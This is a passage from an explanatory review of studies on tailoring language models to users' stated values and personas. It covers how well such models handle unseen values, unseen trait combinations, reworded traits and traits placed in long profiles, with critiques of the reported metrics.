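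The model usually receives a *persona* instead of these directions. A persona contains one or more of 16 replies to forum posts, 16 choices between pairs of replies, and a short written description of the user. Over 90% of the examples come from Reddit. A language model first rates how strongly each reply expresses each dimension. Li and colleagues then take two contrasting replies to the same post, treat one as preferred, and search for other replies and choices that show similar preferences. Each "user" is therefore a composite of many anonymous people.

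A language model writes the descriptions after comparing the preferred and rejected replies, so each description reveals part of the answer that AlignXpert then has to predict, as the physics tutor's message does in the Janus test. Accuracy is 91% with these written descriptions and about 60% or less with past replies or choices.

Accuracy is how often the trained model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one by a wider margin than a reference model does. Chance is 50%. AlignXpert has two versions, both trained with DPO. One takes the persona directly as input. For the other, a language model first infers the user's directions from the persona and states the non-neutral ones in words.

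In their preprint, Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) mark which benchmarks share preference dimensions with the training data. AlignX's own test set shares them, but P-SOUPS, which covers expertise, informativeness and style, does not. With past choices as the persona, the direct version trained on 7% of the data scored 53.1% on AlignX and 76.5% on P-SOUPS, so it scored 23.4 points higher on the unseen dimensions.

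The model probably scored higher on P-SOUPS because that test is easier. P-SOUPS has only three dimensions, with a clear direction on each, while AlignX compares real forum replies on any of 90. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the untrained baseline, scored about 50% on both sets, but this doesn't show that they are equally hard, because any model that ignores the persona would score about 50% however easy the pairs are. The share transferred comes to about 900%, which is meaningless. The P-SOUPS dimensions may also not be wholly new, because AlignX has 636 examples on verbosity and 33 on complexity, which are close to informativeness and expertise.

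A reversal test gives better evidence that AlignXpert uses the persona. Li and colleagues reversed all the past choices and checked whether the model's ranking of the two replies reversed too. On P-SOUPS, the ranking reversed in about 60% of cases for both versions of AlignXpert, compared with 5% to 15% for three untrained models. On AlignX, it reversed in 37% of cases for the direct version and 51% for the other version.

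### What the 1.91% compares

According to the abstract, AlignXpert has "1.91% higher accuracy on novel dimensions". This figure comes from a separate experiment with two preference dimensions that AlignX lacks, humour (witty or serious) and pragmatism (practical or theoretical). Both are distinct from the original 90 dimensions, with a correlation of at most 0.10 with any of them.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned both AlignXpert and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 6,355 examples covering two new dimensions, humour and pragmatism, then tested both models on 1,000 more. AlignXpert reached 53.73% and Llama 51.82%. The difference of 1.91 percentage points shows how much earlier training on AlignX helps a model learn a new preference. It doesn't show how well the model follows a preference it has never trained on.

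The advantage is also small. The 53.73% score comes from the version that works from inferred directions, while Llama was trained on the persona directly. When both use the direct method, they differ by 1.73 points and both score close to chance. Li and colleagues report that the advantage is statistically significant. With 1,000 items, each score has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so the significance must depend on comparing the models item by item.

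### New people

A profile can also be new because it belongs to a new person. Sorensen and colleagues tested this case by holding out half their raters.

Sorensen and colleagues use a system with two parts. The first, a language model without any special training, takes some of a person's ratings and writes a profile listing the values or beliefs that might explain them. It is prompted to give general beliefs and is allowed to speculate. The second part, the decoder, is the fine-tuned Gemma 2 model. It takes this profile and a new question and predicts how likely the person is to choose each answer. The researchers train only the decoder, which helps keep the profiles in ordinary language because the two parts can't develop a private code by training together.

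To measure what a profile is worth, they train another decoder that gets no information about the person and compare the prediction losses:

usable information = loss without the profile − loss with the profile

The share of predictive information that a profile keeps is the reduction in loss from using the profile, divided by the reduction from using the person's original ratings. On OpinionQA, a survey of American opinions, the loss was 0.987 with no information about the person, 0.870 with a profile and 0.829 with up to 32 of the person's ratings. The profile therefore reduced the loss by 0.117, compared with 0.158 for the ratings, and so kept 74% of the information. Accuracy was 52.0% with no information, 60.3% with a profile and 62.3% with the ratings. The share of information kept was above 70% on all four of the larger datasets.

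This percentage compares two ways of describing the same new people. It is not the share of the decoder's performance that transfers to new people, and it would be the same even if the decoder did far better on people from its training. Sorensen and colleagues report losses only for held-out people, so their results show a useful gain on unseen profiles but can't be used to measure the gap between seen and unseen ones.

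The share also depends on which model writes the profile. The figures above are for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On a hate speech dataset, its profiles kept 76% of the information, while those written by the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 kept 18%. On a toxicity dataset, predictions were worse with Gemma's profiles than with no profile. A decoder may therefore fail on a new person because the profile is poor.

One of the datasets, ValuePrism, tests new values as well as new profiles. It contains judgments of whether an action is moral in light of a particular value, right or duty. Sorensen and colleagues treated each of about 4,500 such values as a person and held out half for testing. This is by far the largest set of held-out values in any of these studies. But the training set has more than 2,000 values, so many of the test values probably closely resemble one of them.

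Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether training carries over to an entirely new dataset. For each of six datasets, they averaged the weights of decoders trained on the other five. The averaged model predicted ratings at least as well as Gemma 2 without this training on every dataset, but worse than a decoder trained on the dataset itself. The ability to use a value profile seems to carry over slightly to a new type of question.

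Another test examined whether changes in the profile have sensible effects on the decoder's predictions. Gemini was given two profiles and two sets of predicted answers and had to match them. It succeeded 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, which suggests that the decoder responds to what the profiles mean. The test used the pairs of profiles with the most different predictions, so subtler differences may be harder to match.

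These results all concern predicting multiple-choice ratings, which is a different task from writing an answer that suits someone. In the one experiment with free text, which used short justifications from a small British opinion dataset, profiles did not significantly improve predictions.

### The scores side by side

In this table, "before" means a model without profile training, except in the last two rows. For humour and pragmatism it means Llama after the same fine-tuning, and for new survey respondents it means a decoder trained without profiles. A dash means there is no comparable score for seen profiles. The "before" figures for MetaAligner follow from the reported improvements.

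| Model | What was new | Before (seen / unseen) | After (seen / unseen) | Gap | Share transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAlign, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 risk categories | 0.182 / 0.091 | 0.408 / 0.293 | 0.115 | 89% |
| The same, SFT stage only | 3 risk categories | 0.182 / 0.091 | 0.238 / 0.189 | 0.049 | 175% |
| CoSAlign, Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 3 risk categories | 0.165 / 0.108 | 0.352 / 0.236 | 0.116 | 68% |
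| CoSAlign, GPT-4o, SFT stage only | 3 risk categories | 0.264 / 0.212 | 0.361 / 0.288 | 0.073 | 78% |
| CoSAlign, GPT-4o mini, SFT stage only | 3 risk categories | 0.275 / 0.212 | 0.376 / 0.289 | 0.087 | 76% |
| MetaAligner 7B | 6 objectives | about 37% / 34% | 63.9% / 48.5% | 15.4 points | about 54% |
| AlignXpert, past choices | 3 dimensions in P-SOUPS | 50.1% / 49.4% | 53.1% / 76.5% | −23.4 points | not meaningful |
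| AlignXpert, fine-tuned again | humour, pragmatism | – / 51.8% | – / 53.7% | – | – |
| Value profile decoder | survey respondents | – / 52.0% | – / 60.3% | – | – |

The gaps are measured in different units, so only the CoSAlign rows are directly comparable. Even in those rows, the share transferred is 68% for one Llama model with the full training and 89% for the other.

### Two meanings of a small gap

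A small gap between seen and unseen profiles can have two explanations. Suppose a model trained on many profiles handles a new value, Ana's wish to keep up the customs she grew up with, almost as well as the values it trained on. The model may have learned to work out what a suitable answer contains from any stated value. Or its training profiles may have included "respect for my heritage", and it treats Ana's value as the same one. To distinguish between these explanations, a test needs values that don't closely resemble any in the training profiles.

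Some of the held-out values above closely resemble trained ones. "Factual" is close to "truthful", one of MetaAligner's four trained objectives. "Length" resembles none of them, and the smaller editors did badly on it. In CoSAlign's templates, a new category fills a familiar slot in a statement about what the model may write. Llama's earlier training had already covered weapons and drugs, so it only had to learn to take the slot into account. This is real and useful transfer, but it is far from understanding an unfamiliar outlook on life.

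To measure the effect of resemblance, researchers could rank unseen values by their closeness to the nearest training value and report scores along that ranking. People or a language model would have to judge closeness, because overlap in wording is a poor guide to meaning. If scores stayed level as the distance grew, resemblance would be unlikely to explain them.

A gap can also be small because training achieved little. With the SFT stage alone, CoSAlign's gap on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is 0.049, less than half that of the full method. But the SFT-only model scores 0.189 on unseen configs, compared with 0.293 for the full method, so choosing the model with the smaller gap would mean choosing the one that does worse on new configs.

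Differences in difficulty are easier to remove. Zhang and colleagues could train a second model that includes weapons, drugs and sexual content but leaves out three other categories. Each of those six categories would then be seen for one model and unseen for the other, so the comparison would no longer depend on which categories are harder. Romanova and colleagues did this by training on each half of their users in turn.

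The small number of held-out values is harder to fix. The 3,200 prompts make CoSAlign's scores fairly precise for the three categories it held out, but three is a very small sample of new values. MetaAligner adds six objectives, and AlignXpert's own experiment adds two dimensions, which it then trained on. ValuePrism is large enough to show how performance varies across new values. Sorensen and colleagues could also use it to measure the gap between seen and unseen values by testing the decoder on new questions about the values in its training half.

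## Can a model combine traits it has only seen apart?

The three categories left out of CoSAlign's training were new to the model. Most new profiles are probably less unfamiliar, because the model has seen each of their traits, but not in that combination. Nineteen values at three levels each allow about a billion profiles, but there are only 57 settings of a single value. A training set can easily include all 57, so for most new users a profile-trained model has to recombine what it has learned.

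### A grid with missing cells

A compositional split tests whether it can. Suppose profiles vary in only two respects, what the user puts first and what form of advice they want:

| | Wants options | Wants a recommendation | Wants questions to think over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family security first | held out | trained | trained |
| Achievement first | trained | trained | held out |
| Tradition first | trained | held out | trained |

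Ana's profile belongs in the top left cell and Ben's in the centre. The model trains on six cells, and the test uses the other three.

Each row and each column must keep at least one trained cell. If researchers held out the whole top row, no training profile would put family security first, and a poor answer to Ana could be due to either the new value or the new combination. Three trained cells, one in each row and column, would meet this condition but make a poor training set. If everyone who puts security first also wants a recommendation, the responses alone can't show which clause leads to the discussion of schools and which to the firm verdict.

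Whether the trained cells hold enough information depends on how the traits interact. Let s be some measurable feature of a suitable answer, such as how much of it concerns the family. Then

s(security, options) = s(security, recommendation) + s(achievement, options) − s(achievement, recommendation) + interaction

Training covers the first three terms on the right. The interaction is the effect specific to Ana's combination of traits. If it is zero, a model that has learned each trait's separate effect will get her answer right, but if it is large, the model needs information that the trained cells don't contain.

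### Emotions and dialogue acts

Some of the cleanest tests come from controlled text generation, an older field with simple traits, like topic or tone, and models that are tiny by current standards. In *Seen to Unseen*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used everyday conversations in which each reply has one of six emotions and one of four dialogue acts, such as informing or asking a question. They trained on 18 of the 24 emotion-act pairs and tested on the other 6. The four methods in the table below build on the small version of DialoGPT (117 million parameters). Separate classifiers checked whether each reply had the requested emotion and act.

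| Method | Emotion, seen pairs | Emotion, unseen pairs | Act, seen pairs | Act, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, no further training | – | 50.36% | – | 27.82% |
| Fine-tuned without codes | – | 62.74% | – | 35.66% |
| CTRL (control codes) | 71.27% | 67.34% | 43.15% | 33.50% |
| DCG | 71.07% | 70.66% | 39.09% | 38.98% |

CTRL puts a code for each requested attribute in front of the conversation and fine-tunes the whole model. Its scores fell 3.9 points on emotion and 9.7 on act when the pair was new. On acts, it did worse than a model that received no codes. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the seen pairs. Nothing in CTRL's training forces the model to treat the two codes separately. It can learn to treat "surprise plus inform" as a unit, which leads to errors when "inform" appears with another emotion.

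Their own method, DCG, changes two things. It leaves DialoGPT's weights alone and passes the words for the requested attributes through one small network, whose output goes in front of the conversation. Every attribute value shares this network, so no pair gets parameters of its own. DCG also adds a loss that compares the true pair with false ones:

L = −log [ P(r|d,c) / ( P(r|d,c) + Σ P(r|d,c′) ) ]

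Here r is the real reply, d the conversation so far, c the reply's true pair of attributes, and each c′ a false pair that differs from c in at least one attribute. The loss falls as the reply becomes more probable under its true pair than under the false ones. Since a false pair may be wrong in only one attribute, the model has to attend to both. The loss compares attribute pairs for a fixed reply, much as the swapped-profile check does with profiles, whereas DPO with profiles compares two replies under the same profile. Without this loss, DCG's emotion accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 70.66% to 60.41%, though its act accuracy barely changed.

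DCG drops only 0.41 points on emotion and 0.11 on act. The drop on act is small partly because DCG is already about 4 points worse than CTRL on the acts of seen pairs. Its 5.5-point lead over CTRL on unseen pairs is a more useful measure of how it handles new combinations. Even so, it produced the requested act only 39% of the time, with four acts to choose from.

Zeng and colleagues also tested personas, which are closer to value profiles. Each persona was made of four or five sentences such as "I like to skate". They trained on 11,566 personas and tested on 873 new combinations. Human raters gave DCG 2.17 out of 3 and CTRL 1.70 for how well the replies reflected the persona. The study compared seen with unseen combinations only for emotions and acts.

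### Commands in plain words

A profile consists of sentences, which may recombine more easily than codes because the model has already learned what the words mean. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (Zhang, Glass and He, 2022) replaced codes with written commands, using a grammar that phrases each command in many ways. A typical command is to write a sports news report of a certain length. The model was GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters.

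For each topic in turn, they removed the length instruction from every training command about that topic. For example, the model still saw sports articles of every length, but never a command for a short sports article. They did the same with restaurant and shop reviews, where the attributes were sentiment and length. An output counted as a success only if it got both attributes right.

They compared two ways of using the command. One simply fine-tunes GPT-2 on commands followed by matching texts, which is SFT in the sense used earlier. The other, a version of a method called FUDGE, has one language model write the text without seeing the command, while a classifier steers it word by word:

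P(next word | text so far, command) ∝ P_LM(next word | text so far) × P_classifier(the text fits the command)

| Method | News, all combinations trained | News, combination held out | Reviews, all combinations trained | Reviews, combination held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on commands | 61.2% | 59.3% | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Guided by a classifier | 91.4% | 54.8% | 64.0% | 4.6% |

The fine-tuned model lost one or two points. The guided model was far better on familiar combinations, but its score fell sharply on new ones, and its writing also deteriorated. This is probably because its classifier had never scored a command with both that topic and a length, and errors at each word add up over a whole text. Both columns cover the same combinations, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the drop.

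In another experiment, Zhang, Glass and He left one news topic out of training. The fine-tuned model then produced that topic on request only 22% of the time, compared with 97% for the topics it had trained on. With no command, the rate was 1%. So a model that recombined familiar attributes almost without loss did poorly on a new one. CoSAlign did much better with new categories, but its model was more than sixty times larger, and its earlier training had already included them.

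### Which cells are missing

Leaving some combinations out of training hurts a model more than leaving out others. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces CompMCTG, a benchmark that varies which combinations are held out. It uses four collections of reviews with 8 to 40 combinations of attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense. The trained methods build on GPT-2 Medium, which has about 355 million parameters.

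*Hold-Out*, the easiest split, leaves out one combination at a time. *Few-Shot* is the hardest and trains on the fewest combinations that still include every attribute, like the three-cell version of the grid. Between them is *ACD*, for "attribute compound divergence", which holds out half the combinations and picks the half that differs most from the training half. It looks at pairs of attributes, such as "negative" with "past tense". If pair i makes up a share pᵢ of all pairs in the training half and qᵢ in the held-out half, the divergence is

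D = 1 − Σ pᵢ^α · qᵢ^(1−α)

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. D is 0 when both halves contain the same pairs in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no pair in common. A search then looks for the split with the highest D.

Averaged over the four collections, the share of attributes that the generated texts got right was:

| Method | Hold-Out, seen / unseen | ACD, seen / unseen | Few-Shot, seen / unseen |
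|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9% / 75.1% | 77.8% / 70.0% | 77.9% / 65.9% |
| DCG | 79.7% / 76.7% | 78.4% / 67.7% | 78.9% / 59.3% |
| Distributional Lens | 84.8% / 55.6% | 85.5% / 49.5% | 87.8% / 51.5% |
| Llama 2, prompted | 62.6% / 40.8% | 63.0% / 42.1% | 62.8% / 43.0% |
| ChatGPT (2023), prompted | 56.6% / 49.2% | 57.1% / 49.8% | 56.6% / 49.5% |

DCG loses its advantage over CTRL on the harder splits. With the fewest training combinations, DCG drops almost 20 points and CTRL drops 12. Distributional Lens, which learns each attribute separately and then looks for where they overlap, is the best method in the table on seen combinations, but it drops 29 points when a single combination is missing from training. Other designs that train traits separately and combine them afterwards may have the same problem. Poole and Jahanbakhsh do this with their add-ons for Schwartz values, although their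 technique is different and their model is more than twenty times larger. The two prompted models received five examples each and no training, and both are long out of date.

A random split can also hide the problem. On the collection with 40 combinations, Zhong and colleagues compared ACD with a random division into halves. Under ACD, CTRL lost 5.65% of its accuracy and DCG lost 1.97%, but under the random division both losses were near zero. A random half usually contains combinations similar to each held-out one. Similarly, most people in a random sample of new users will probably resemble someone in the training data.

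Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Meta-MCTG, makes the model practise recombination during training. Suppose one batch of examples contains positive texts about sport in the past tense and negative texts about films in the present tense. A second batch recombines these attributes, for example into positive texts about films in the past tense. A temporary copy of the model takes one learning step on the first batch, and the method measures how well this copy does on the second. The real model then updates to reduce both losses:

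total loss = L(θ; B₁) + λ · L(θ − α∇L(θ; B₁); B₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the two batches, θ stands for the trainable weights, α is now the size of the learning step, and λ sets how much the second term counts. That term is low only if what the model learns from some combinations also helps it with others.

Accuracy on unseen combinations rose in 17 of 18 comparisons, by at most 3.64 points. Half of the changes were smaller than 0.6 points, so the gain is modest. The method also can't run on the Few-Shot split, where a remedy would be most useful, because the training data there contains no recombinations for it to use.

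### Combinations that are unusual among people

A sports article can easily be short or long, but people's traits tend to come in clusters. A language model learns these clusters from pretraining text, before any profile training. Pretraining is in effect an unplanned compositional split, with many examples of some trait combinations and few of others.

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) measured the effect in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They call a persona *incongruous* if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, as with a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Each such combination is unusual, but in the survey they used, 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

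Each of their personas combines one demographic label with one stance on a political, racial or gender issue. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama 2, were asked to write statements that such a person would agree with. GPT-4 then classified each statement as supporting the requested stance or its opposite, and its classifications closely matched those of human raters. On average, the share of statements supporting the requested stance was 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones.

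The political personas show the effect most clearly. When the prompt gave only a stance, the models followed it 91.6% of the time. Adding a label that fit the stance raised this to 92.5%, while adding one that clashed with it lowered it to 75.9%. The prompt stated the stance plainly in all three cases, so the drop of nearly 16 points came from the label. Liu, Diab and Fried suggest that the models overgeneralize from the label and write what most people in that group would say.

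Stronger models sometimes still did worse on incongruous personas. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no gap on race and gender, but on politics it fell from 100% for congruous personas to 83.5% for incongruous ones. Llama 2 Chat did about equally well on incongruous political personas at 7 and 70 billion parameters, while Tulu 2, a related model trained with DPO, improved from 69.5% at the smaller size to 81.5% at the larger. All of these models date from 2023, and none was trained on many profiles.

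Ana is mildly incongruous herself, because she wants to make her own decisions but puts her family's security first, and self-direction is roughly opposite security and tradition in Schwartz's circle. If she also says she wants to keep the customs she grew up with, a model may assume she would welcome firm guidance and drop the clause about options. Profile training could correct this if the training profiles include enough people like her. Survey-based profiles will include such people only as often as they occur, and model-written profiles may include even fewer.

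### When attributes weaken one another

More recently, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on personas that combine many attributes, whether or not the attributes clash. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, they gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from age and country to politics and hobbies. They sampled the attributes so that unusual combinations would occur, and removed inconsistent combinations by hand. Most of the models have 4 to 32 billion parameters.

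The models followed single traits well but exaggerated them. On a 44-item personality questionnaire, the correlation between the level a persona assigned and the level its answers showed was 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. But its personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by 13.7 standard deviations on average, whereas psychologists call a difference of 2 "huge". As a population, the personas formed tight clusters and left much of the range of real people empty, which Xiao and colleagues call *persona collapse*. Some clustering is expected when personas describe each trait only as low, neutral or high. But Qwen3-32B's answers also clustered when it received profiles of 2,058 real people, whose own answers were evenly spread.

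On 131 moral scenarios, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. Xiao and colleagues argue that models keep the few attributes that seem most salient for a task and discard the rest, which would be a serious failure for value profiles. But there are no human answers to these scenarios, so it is unclear how much of the variation politics should explain.

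The same paper also reports that fine-tuning on personas narrows the population further. In the personality data, Llama 3.1 8B's personas closely matched 47% of the human respondents. A version fine-tuned on literary characters closely matched 16%, and 84% of its answers were the middle option. On the moral scenarios, however, the fine-tuned model used more of the answer scale than it had before fine-tuning. Training to play fictional characters is also quite different from training to advise users with stated values, so this is weak evidence that profile training would have the same effect.

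In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) built personas by starting with age and gender, then adding education, decision style and background. At each stage they measured the average distance between a model's internal states for different personas. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, this distance fell from 14.38 to 5.90 as attributes were added, though it should have risen if the attributes' effects simply added up. Neither longer prompts nor paraphrases explained the fall, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute it to interference between attributes.

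Richer personas did worse on a set of marketing predictions, although closer internal states don't have to mean worse answers. Simple age-and-gender personas reached 61.8% accuracy, while detailed customer profiles written by experts reached 50.7%. The two kinds differ in content as well as length, so the number of attributes may not be the cause. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that combinations of the same size behave very differently. Some stay distinct and match human responses fairly well, so an average over combinations can hide those where the model fails.

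*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares responses to one cue about the user with responses to two. In three models, two cues together moved the response about two-thirds as far as the sum of their separate effects. The way the movement is measured could explain part of this shortfall. If the measure behaves like straight-line distance, two equal shifts in unrelated directions combine to 1.41 times the size of one, or 71% of their sum, even when neither weakens the other.

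*As X, Do Y* (2026) finds that the internal effects of a persona and a task roughly add together. This held across 48 combinations in two instruction-tuned models of about 2 billion parameters, at least near the point where the model forms its answer. Two traits of one person have more opportunity to interfere than a persona and a task, which do different jobs in a prompt, because both traits affect what the person would want said.

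### From topic and length to values

The old experiments probably exaggerate the difficulty of learning what each trait label means. Models like CTRL had to learn what each code did from the training examples, while a current model has already learned what "family security" means from text that includes descriptions of people who value both it and their independence. Even GPT-2 small, once fine-tuned on plain commands, recombined attributes with little loss in performance. A current model trained on value profiles should do at least as well with ordinary combinations of familiar values.

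But topic and length are close to the ideal case of zero interaction, since an article's length doesn't depend on whether it covers sport. Values interact more, because the meaning of respecting Ana's independence depends on her other values. Ben might show independence by leaving a safe employer, while Ana might show it by turning down the salary that everyone expects her to accept. The weight of a value is also relative. "Important" means less in a profile where five other things are very important, and sometimes a request makes it impossible to serve them all.

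The usual scoring would miss much of this. CompMCTG checks one attribute at a time, which is reasonable for tense and sentiment. But an answer to Ana could list three career options, end with a paragraph about her children, and pass separate checks for options and family. A good answer would choose and describe the options with her family in mind.

Researchers could test this directly for values by training one model on a full grid of value profiles and another on the same grid with some cells missing, as Zhang, Glass and He did. They would choose the missing cells by divergence instead of at random. Survey data like the 959 responses that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used would show how common each missing combination is among people. If the second model did worse than the first only on rare combinations, associations from pretraining would be the likely cause, and the obvious next step would be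 to add profiles of unusual people. If it also did worse on common combinations, it would have learned profiles as wholes, as CTRL seems to have done with its pairs of codes.

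## Does a value keep its effect when it is reworded or placed in a longer profile?

A value can strongly affect a model's response when it appears in one profile and barely affect it in another, even when both users mean the same thing. Ana might put her family's security on its own line or mention it on the third page of a life history. She might also word it differently from the people in the training data.

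In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a detailed study of how an attribute's effect changes when it is reworded or placed in a longer profile. They tested 57 attributes, from age, health and hobbies to risk tolerance and core values, on seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model from the OLMo, Tülu, Llama or Qwen family and the same model after ordinary assistant training. None of these models was trained on value profiles, so the results are indirect evidence about models that were.

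### The effect of one attribute

Each prompt contains a short statement about a person, such as "You accept moderate risk", followed by a situation and two options, A and B. The model has to answer with one letter. Its preference is the log odds, ln[P(A)/P(B)]. A *persona effect* is the change in log odds when one attribute changes and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

Suppose option A is to start a business and option B is to keep a secure job. For a person who accepts high risk, a model gives A a probability of 80%, so the log odds of A are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. For a person who avoids risk, it gives each option 50%, so the log odds are 0. The effect of risk tolerance on this question is the difference, 1.39.

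A *gain* is the multiplier that relates effects in two settings. If the same change in risk tolerance has an effect of 1.39 under one prompt and 0.97 under another, the gain from the first to the second is 0.97/1.39, or 0.7. Zhou and colleagues mostly calculate gains between a base model and its trained version, but also between two prompts for the same model.

Gains differ between attributes, so a new setting can change their relative effects as well as the model's overall responsiveness. When OLMo-3 went through SFT, the effects grew in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks (giving opinions, making decisions and judging other people's behaviour).

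### A new wording

If a developer measures how strongly a model responds to each attribute and then changes the prompt, the old measurements might still hold. If the new wording makes every effect stronger or weaker by the same factor, multiplying the measurements by one number might be enough. Otherwise, the developer might have to refit, learning a separate gain for each attribute and task.

Zhou and colleagues compared these options in six assistant models, fitting the gains on 181 questions and testing them on 45 new ones. Their score is

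Q² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (squared size of the effects)

This is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a prediction that the attributes have no effect at all.

| Model | Old effects, unchanged | Old effects times one number | Refitted gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
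| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

Most of the effect remains under the new wording. In five of the six models, the old measurements predict the new ones fairly well without any adjustment. Qwen3 is the exception, but a single multiplier raises its score to 0.810, so the new wording mainly changed the overall strength of its responses. Refitting the gains adds another 1.5 to 4.6 points (a point is 0.01) over a single multiplier, and this improvement is significant in four models. The new wording therefore also modestly changes which attributes matter most. Even with refitted gains, 16% to 25% of the squared effects remain unexplained.

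The main rewording test is less direct. It checks whether the pattern of gains that describes what assistant training did to each attribute under the old wording also holds under the new wording. In all six pairs tested, refitting the pattern was 0.8 to 3.9 points better than reusing the old one with a single amplitude (one multiplier for the whole pattern). In OLMo-3, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1, the old pattern predicted worse than using the same gain for every attribute.

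Other changes often did less damage. When only the four worked examples in the prompt changed, refitted patterns beat reused ones by 0.6 to 1.4 points, a difference that was significant only in OLMo-3. In a separate test of 16 attributes, the researchers placed the person in different countries, and the reused patterns came within about 0.2 points of refitted ones in all five models.

### Why a correlation of 0.98 can mislead

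Zhou and colleagues changed both the wording and the examples, then compared the old and new patterns of gains. After they subtracted the average gain, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.15 to 0.63. Without that subtraction it was 0.97 to 0.99, so a developer who simply compared the old and new gains would probably see no problem.

An example with two attributes shows how this happens. Suppose that under one wording, training multiplies the effect of security by 1.1 and that of achievement by 0.9. Under another wording it does the reverse. Without subtracting the average, the correlation is

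(1.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.1) / (1.1² + 0.9²) = 1.98 / 2.02 = 0.98

The figure is high because all the gains are close to 1. Subtracting the average gain leaves +0.1 for one attribute and −0.1 for the other under the first wording, and the reverse under the second, so the correlation becomes −1. If the two effects are equally large, using the first wording's pattern to predict the second produces about four times the squared error of predicting the same gain for both attributes.

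### How much the wording changed

The rewording in these tests was mild, since the statement of the attribute kept nearly the same words. The original prompt introduces the person with "Persona:" and addresses them as "you". The new one uses "Profile of the respondent:", describes the person in the third person and asks which option the respondent would select.

Ana's rewording in the first section went much further, keeping almost none of her original words. A full paraphrase like this probably disturbs a model at least as much as new labels and a new grammatical person do, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one. To check whether the change of perspective was responsible, they compared prompts that ask the model to answer *as* the person with prompts that ask it to *predict* the person's answer. Patterns carried over no better between prompts with the same perspective.

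Conveying a trait indirectly is a larger change in form. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected the prompts that 47 papers used to describe demographic groups to language models. They found three ways of assigning the role: telling the model "You are a Hispanic woman", asking it to think of a Hispanic woman, or presenting her answers to an interviewer. They also found three ways of conveying the demographics: an ordinary description, a form-like label ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

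The study tested all nine combinations on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios and answered survey questions. Interview formats and names led to less stereotyped text, survey answers closer to those of real people, and smaller disparities between groups. OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters did best and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion did worse, so using a larger model does not reliably solve these problems.

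Lutz and colleagues suggest that names reduce stereotypes because explicit labels are more closely tied to stereotypes in the training text. For example, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial and ethnic groups, though every prompt was in English. If names reduced stereotypes only because they were a weaker signal, they would reduce every effect, and the survey answers should not have moved closer to those of the group.

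The wording of a value might also change its effect. "Tradition is important to me" could lead the model to answer as a stereotypical traditional person, while "I still cook my grandmother's recipes on feast days" could lead to a more specific answer. The model could also treat the second sentence as a remark about food. Studies of demographic prompts can't show which is more likely.

### One line in a long profile

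To study the effect of a single trait in a long profile, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of synthetic profiles that differed in only one line. They either inserted a line about a psychological or emotional trait or replaced an existing line about something like worldview or religious belief. The profiles described fictional people, and the longest made a prompt of nearly 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words).

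In the base models, a trait placed in a longer profile kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. In the invented example, risk tolerance alone raised the probability of starting a business from 50% to 80%. With 5% of that effect, it would raise the probability to less than 52%. Assistant training made little difference. In the three trained Qwen models, the trait kept about 9% to 12.5% of its effect.

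The relative strength of the traits changed too. For inserted lines, refitted gains beat a single multiplier by 7 to 13 points in four of the six pairs, but for replaced lines they had no significant advantage. Even the largest improvement reduced the typical prediction error by only about 0.1 log odds, because the effects inside a profile are so small.

There are reasons to be careful with the 2% to 10%. The experiment doesn't separate the meaning of the surrounding text from its length or from the position of the inserted line. Surrounding the trait with the same amount of text that reveals nothing about the person could help separate them. Rounding is also a problem, because most of the profile tests used a 16-bit number format. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5 tests at higher precision, they found that the rounding differences in the base model had been larger than the effect.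 The base model's remaining effect fell from 5.4% to 3.3%. They did not repeat the test for the other five pairs.

The test also measures only the model's preference for one of two letters. A trait with little influence on that choice could still affect a written answer, for instance by changing which considerations it includes. The letter a model favours also doesn't always match the answer it would write out.

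Some loss of effect in a longer profile is also appropriate. When a prompt contains only one fact about a person, the model may exaggerate it, as Xiao and colleagues found with single personality traits. A long profile gives the model other relevant facts. If Ana's life history shows that she turned down three risky jobs, one line about accepting risk should count for less than it would by itself.

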